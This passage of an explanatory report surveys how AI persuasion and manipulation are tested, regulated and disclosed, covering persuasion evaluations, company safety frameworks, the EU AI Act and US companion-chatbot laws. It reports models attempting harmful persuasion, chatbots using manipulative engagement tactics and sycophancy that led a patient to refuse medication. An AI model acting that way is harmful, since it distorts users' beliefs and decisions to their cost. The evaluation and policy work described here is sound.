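How persuasive a model is also says little about what it will argue for. A very persuasive model might refuse to recruit for a terrorist group, while a mediocre one might try. The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), measures this willingness with simulated conversations:

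1. One model plays a person who strongly doubts a statement. Its starting belief is a random whole number from 0 to 20.
2. The model under test has to persuade this simulated person that the statement is true.
3. A third model reads the whole conversation but judges only the latest message, deciding whether it is an attempt to persuade.
4. A separate check can identify refusals and explain why a reply counts as one.

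The test counts failed attempts at persuasion too, because a bad argument for a harmful act might still sway someone vulnerable, or a few of the millions of people who could receive it. The researchers found that many leading models often attempted such persuasion.

They left changes in the simulated person's belief out of their main results. This is sensible, since a model playing a sceptic may be easier or harder to persuade than a real one, but it means the test can't measure how much harm an attempt would do. Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments measured both a model's willingness to persuade and its effect on real people.

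Tests with human participants are the most informative and the most expensive. Akbulut and colleagues counted how often a model used manipulative tactics, which they call "propensity", and separately measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. Both measures are necessary because a model could manipulate constantly without success, or change many minds by fair means. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the study as part of its work on tracking dangerous capabilities.

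These tests involve small stakes and short conversations. Their other main limit is that it is unclear what result should stop a release. The chatbot told to manipulate changed more people's minds on policy than one-sided cards did, but a company can't judge from that result whether the model is too dangerous to sell.

Anthropic tests whether a model can run a whole influence campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, describes an imitation social media platform with moderators and opponents who push back. One task is to use fake grassroots accounts to discourage people from voting. Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the usual safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

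Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 without safeguards was far from able to run such an operation by itself, and that the released version refused. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the helpful-only model scored within the range the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy for its scores to distinguish strong models, and because its targets were simulated.

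Both reasons are good, but the company still has no answer to the question the test was meant to settle. A harder simulation would fix only the first problem. Testing on real people would fix the second, but researchers can't ethically run a voter suppression campaign on the public to see whether it works.

### What the companies have promised

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. OpenAI originally tracked four risks in its Preparedness Framework: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It graded each from "low" to "critical".

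In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. The last two are the most likely, since propaganda is much older than AI and usually works slowly enough for others to answer it. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

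Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the removal. The main argument against it is that these measures apply mostly to customers who break OpenAI's rules. They don't set a level of persuasiveness above which the company would not release a model, and they don't address harm that involves no rule-breaking, such as a chatbot talking a lonely user into a delusion.

OpenAI's approach also has some merit. The field experiment on stealth persuasion and OpenAI's own reports on influence operations suggest that laboratory scores poorly predict what will happen after release, because they don't measure whether a persuader will reach an audience.

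By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. These are the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this danger (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Two months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed harmful manipulation as one of four main areas of risk.

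The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), calls the threshold "exploratory" because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations in a way that would reasonably result in additional harm "at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

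If a model reaches the threshold, Google must review whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing it to the public, and support that judgement with a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also recommends protecting the model from theft as strongly as models that could help with cyberattacks. It argues against stronger protection, saying that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself.

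That argument works better for a public propaganda campaign than for private advice, because people can't organise a defence against influence they haven't noticed. In Anthropic's experiment, few of the analysts mentioned the agent when explaining choices it had steered.

The threshold also has no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how close a model is to reaching it. Google has a lower level for weapons risks that covers significant but not severe harm, but none for manipulation. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. If every company did this, each could use the others' models to justify accepting the risk of its own.

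According to Anthropic's July 2026 summary of its commitments, its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic did not include manipulation among the risks it described when it announced the framework in December 2025. The company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for persuasion.

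Anthropic says it has two documents because the scaling policy should focus on the catastrophic risks the company considers most important. It says it will address any further legal requirements in separate documents.

OpenAI now has a similar arrangement. Its Preparedness Framework still doesn't track persuasion, and the summary of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives ratings only for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

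The other three risks in that document have tiers describing what increasingly dangerous models could do, but manipulation does not. OpenAI says that its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. xAI, which makes Grok, also assesses harmful manipulation and reports on it alongside weapons and cybersecurity in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

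### The European code of practice

European law probably explains why manipulation appears in OpenAI's and Anthropic's legal documents but not in their voluntary ones. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they meet the same duties.

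Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The code describes it as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. It places particular emphasis on long conversations and on influence that people can't reasonably detect.

Companies have had these duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them for violations since August 2026. The code doesn't set a level at which a model becomes too manipulative. Each company defines its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable, so OpenAI can list manipulation as a risk and define the tiers for it later.

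### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act also bans some manipulative uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A practice is illegal under the ban only if it meets all the conditions in the table. The two cases in the table are a chatbot on a political party's website that openly argues for the party, and a general assistant with hidden instructions to favour one side.

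| Condition | Openly partisan chatbot | Secretly slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Not if it argues honestly | Arguably, since users expect neutral answers |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Hard to show, since people know which side it is on | The instructions are evidence of the aim |
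| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Perhaps a few voters | Perhaps, but hard to prove |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Unlikely | Depends on the subject |

The partisan chatbot almost certainly doesn't violate this ban. It would come closer to a violation if it invented facts, for example by giving voters a false election date. The Act separately classes systems intended to influence votes as "high-risk", but the duties for that class don't apply yet.

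The slanted assistant is a harder case because every sentence it writes may be true, as in the July 2026 pilot in which an assistant gave users only the favourable evidence about social media. A regulator would have to argue that selecting true facts and presenting them as a neutral answer is deceptive. Researchers disagree about this too, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

Proving intent depends on obtaining the model's instructions. An instruction in the system prompt to favour one party would be strong evidence, but users can't normally see it. A company could also produce the slant through training, which leaves no such instruction, and it might say that it had only rewarded answers that people liked.

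The Act makes this somewhat easier because it covers practices that either aim to distort behaviour or have that effect, and a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended harm. The word "purposefully" still causes difficulty. In its guidelines on the ban, which don't bind courts, the European Commission interprets the word broadly, so a system that learned manipulative techniques in training can be covered even if nobody intended it to.

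Causation is hard to prove outside an experiment because there is no control group. Suppose 50 out of 100 people would buy an insurance policy after neutral advice, and 60 buy it after slanted advice. The slant produced ten sales, but nobody can tell which ten of the 60 customers would not have bought the policy otherwise. The Act covers harm to groups as well as individuals, so a regulator could in principle rely on the overall difference. It would still need to know how people behave with a neutral version, and the company is best placed to run that comparison.

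A political case would probably fail on the requirement to show harm. The Act's introductory text mentions, in particular, serious effects on physical or mental health and on financial interests. A changed opinion about a basic income is not one of these, and no regulator should want to argue that voting for a particular party is a harm. The requirement would be much easier to meet if the same hidden instructions steered people into a ruinous investment or away from medical treatment.

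A secret political slant may have a plain purpose but no clear harm. Sycophancy presents the reverse problem. The British patient who cited ChatGPT's advice when he refused his medication was obviously harmed, but there is no sign that anyone wanted the chatbot to give that advice. The ban fits best where someone uses an AI to cheat people out of money, which other laws already forbid.

Another part of the Act bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban applies even without deceptive techniques, so it may cover companion apps more easily, but a regulator must still show that the system distorted someone's behaviour and that significant harm was at least likely.

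### American laws on companion chatbots

California and New York avoid most of these problems of proof by requiring companies that run companion chatbots to take specific precautions, such as displaying a notice. It is much easier to establish whether a company displayed a notice than whether its chatbot impaired someone's judgement.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. Companies must tell users at the start of a conversation that they aren't talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. They must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

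California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person might think it was. Companies must have and publish a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

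Neither law deals directly with the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. A chatbot can answer a goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say, and the exchange will end long before the three-hour reminder is due. An early version of the California bill would have required companies to prevent chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

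Both laws also largely fail to cover delusions, since the procedures they require concern suicide and self-harm. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human might help someone who believes it is in love with them. But it would do little for someone who thinks an AI has confirmed their mathematical discovery, because they already know it's an AI and may trust it for that reason.

### Do labels weaken persuasion?

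Both state laws rely partly on telling people that they are talking to a machine. Since August 2026 the EU has also generally required this, unless it is obvious from the context. There is only weak evidence that such notices make people harder to persuade.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) is the most direct test of AI labels. Participants read an AI-written message about a public policy. The message was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or left unlabeled. On average, the messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so inattention can't explain the result.

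Earlier studies had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author instead of a human. In another, people said they preferred vaccine messages from human authorities. When researchers revealed that an AI had written some advice, however, people thought less of the source but were just as willing to use the advice.

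Some of this disagreement may come from what the studies measured. People asked whether an argument is persuasive may judge its author, and many are reluctant to give a machine credit, even if the argument changes their own opinion. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on quarrels found the same split between trust and influence.

A label could even make people easier to persuade, if Tomaino's finding that people argue back less against an AI also holds for politics.

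A label that discloses the persuader's aim might be more useful than "Written by AI", which doesn't show who instructed the AI or what they wanted. But disclosing the aim may not protect people much. In earlier experiments, chatbots still changed the views of American voters and conspiracy believers who knew that the AI would try to persuade them.
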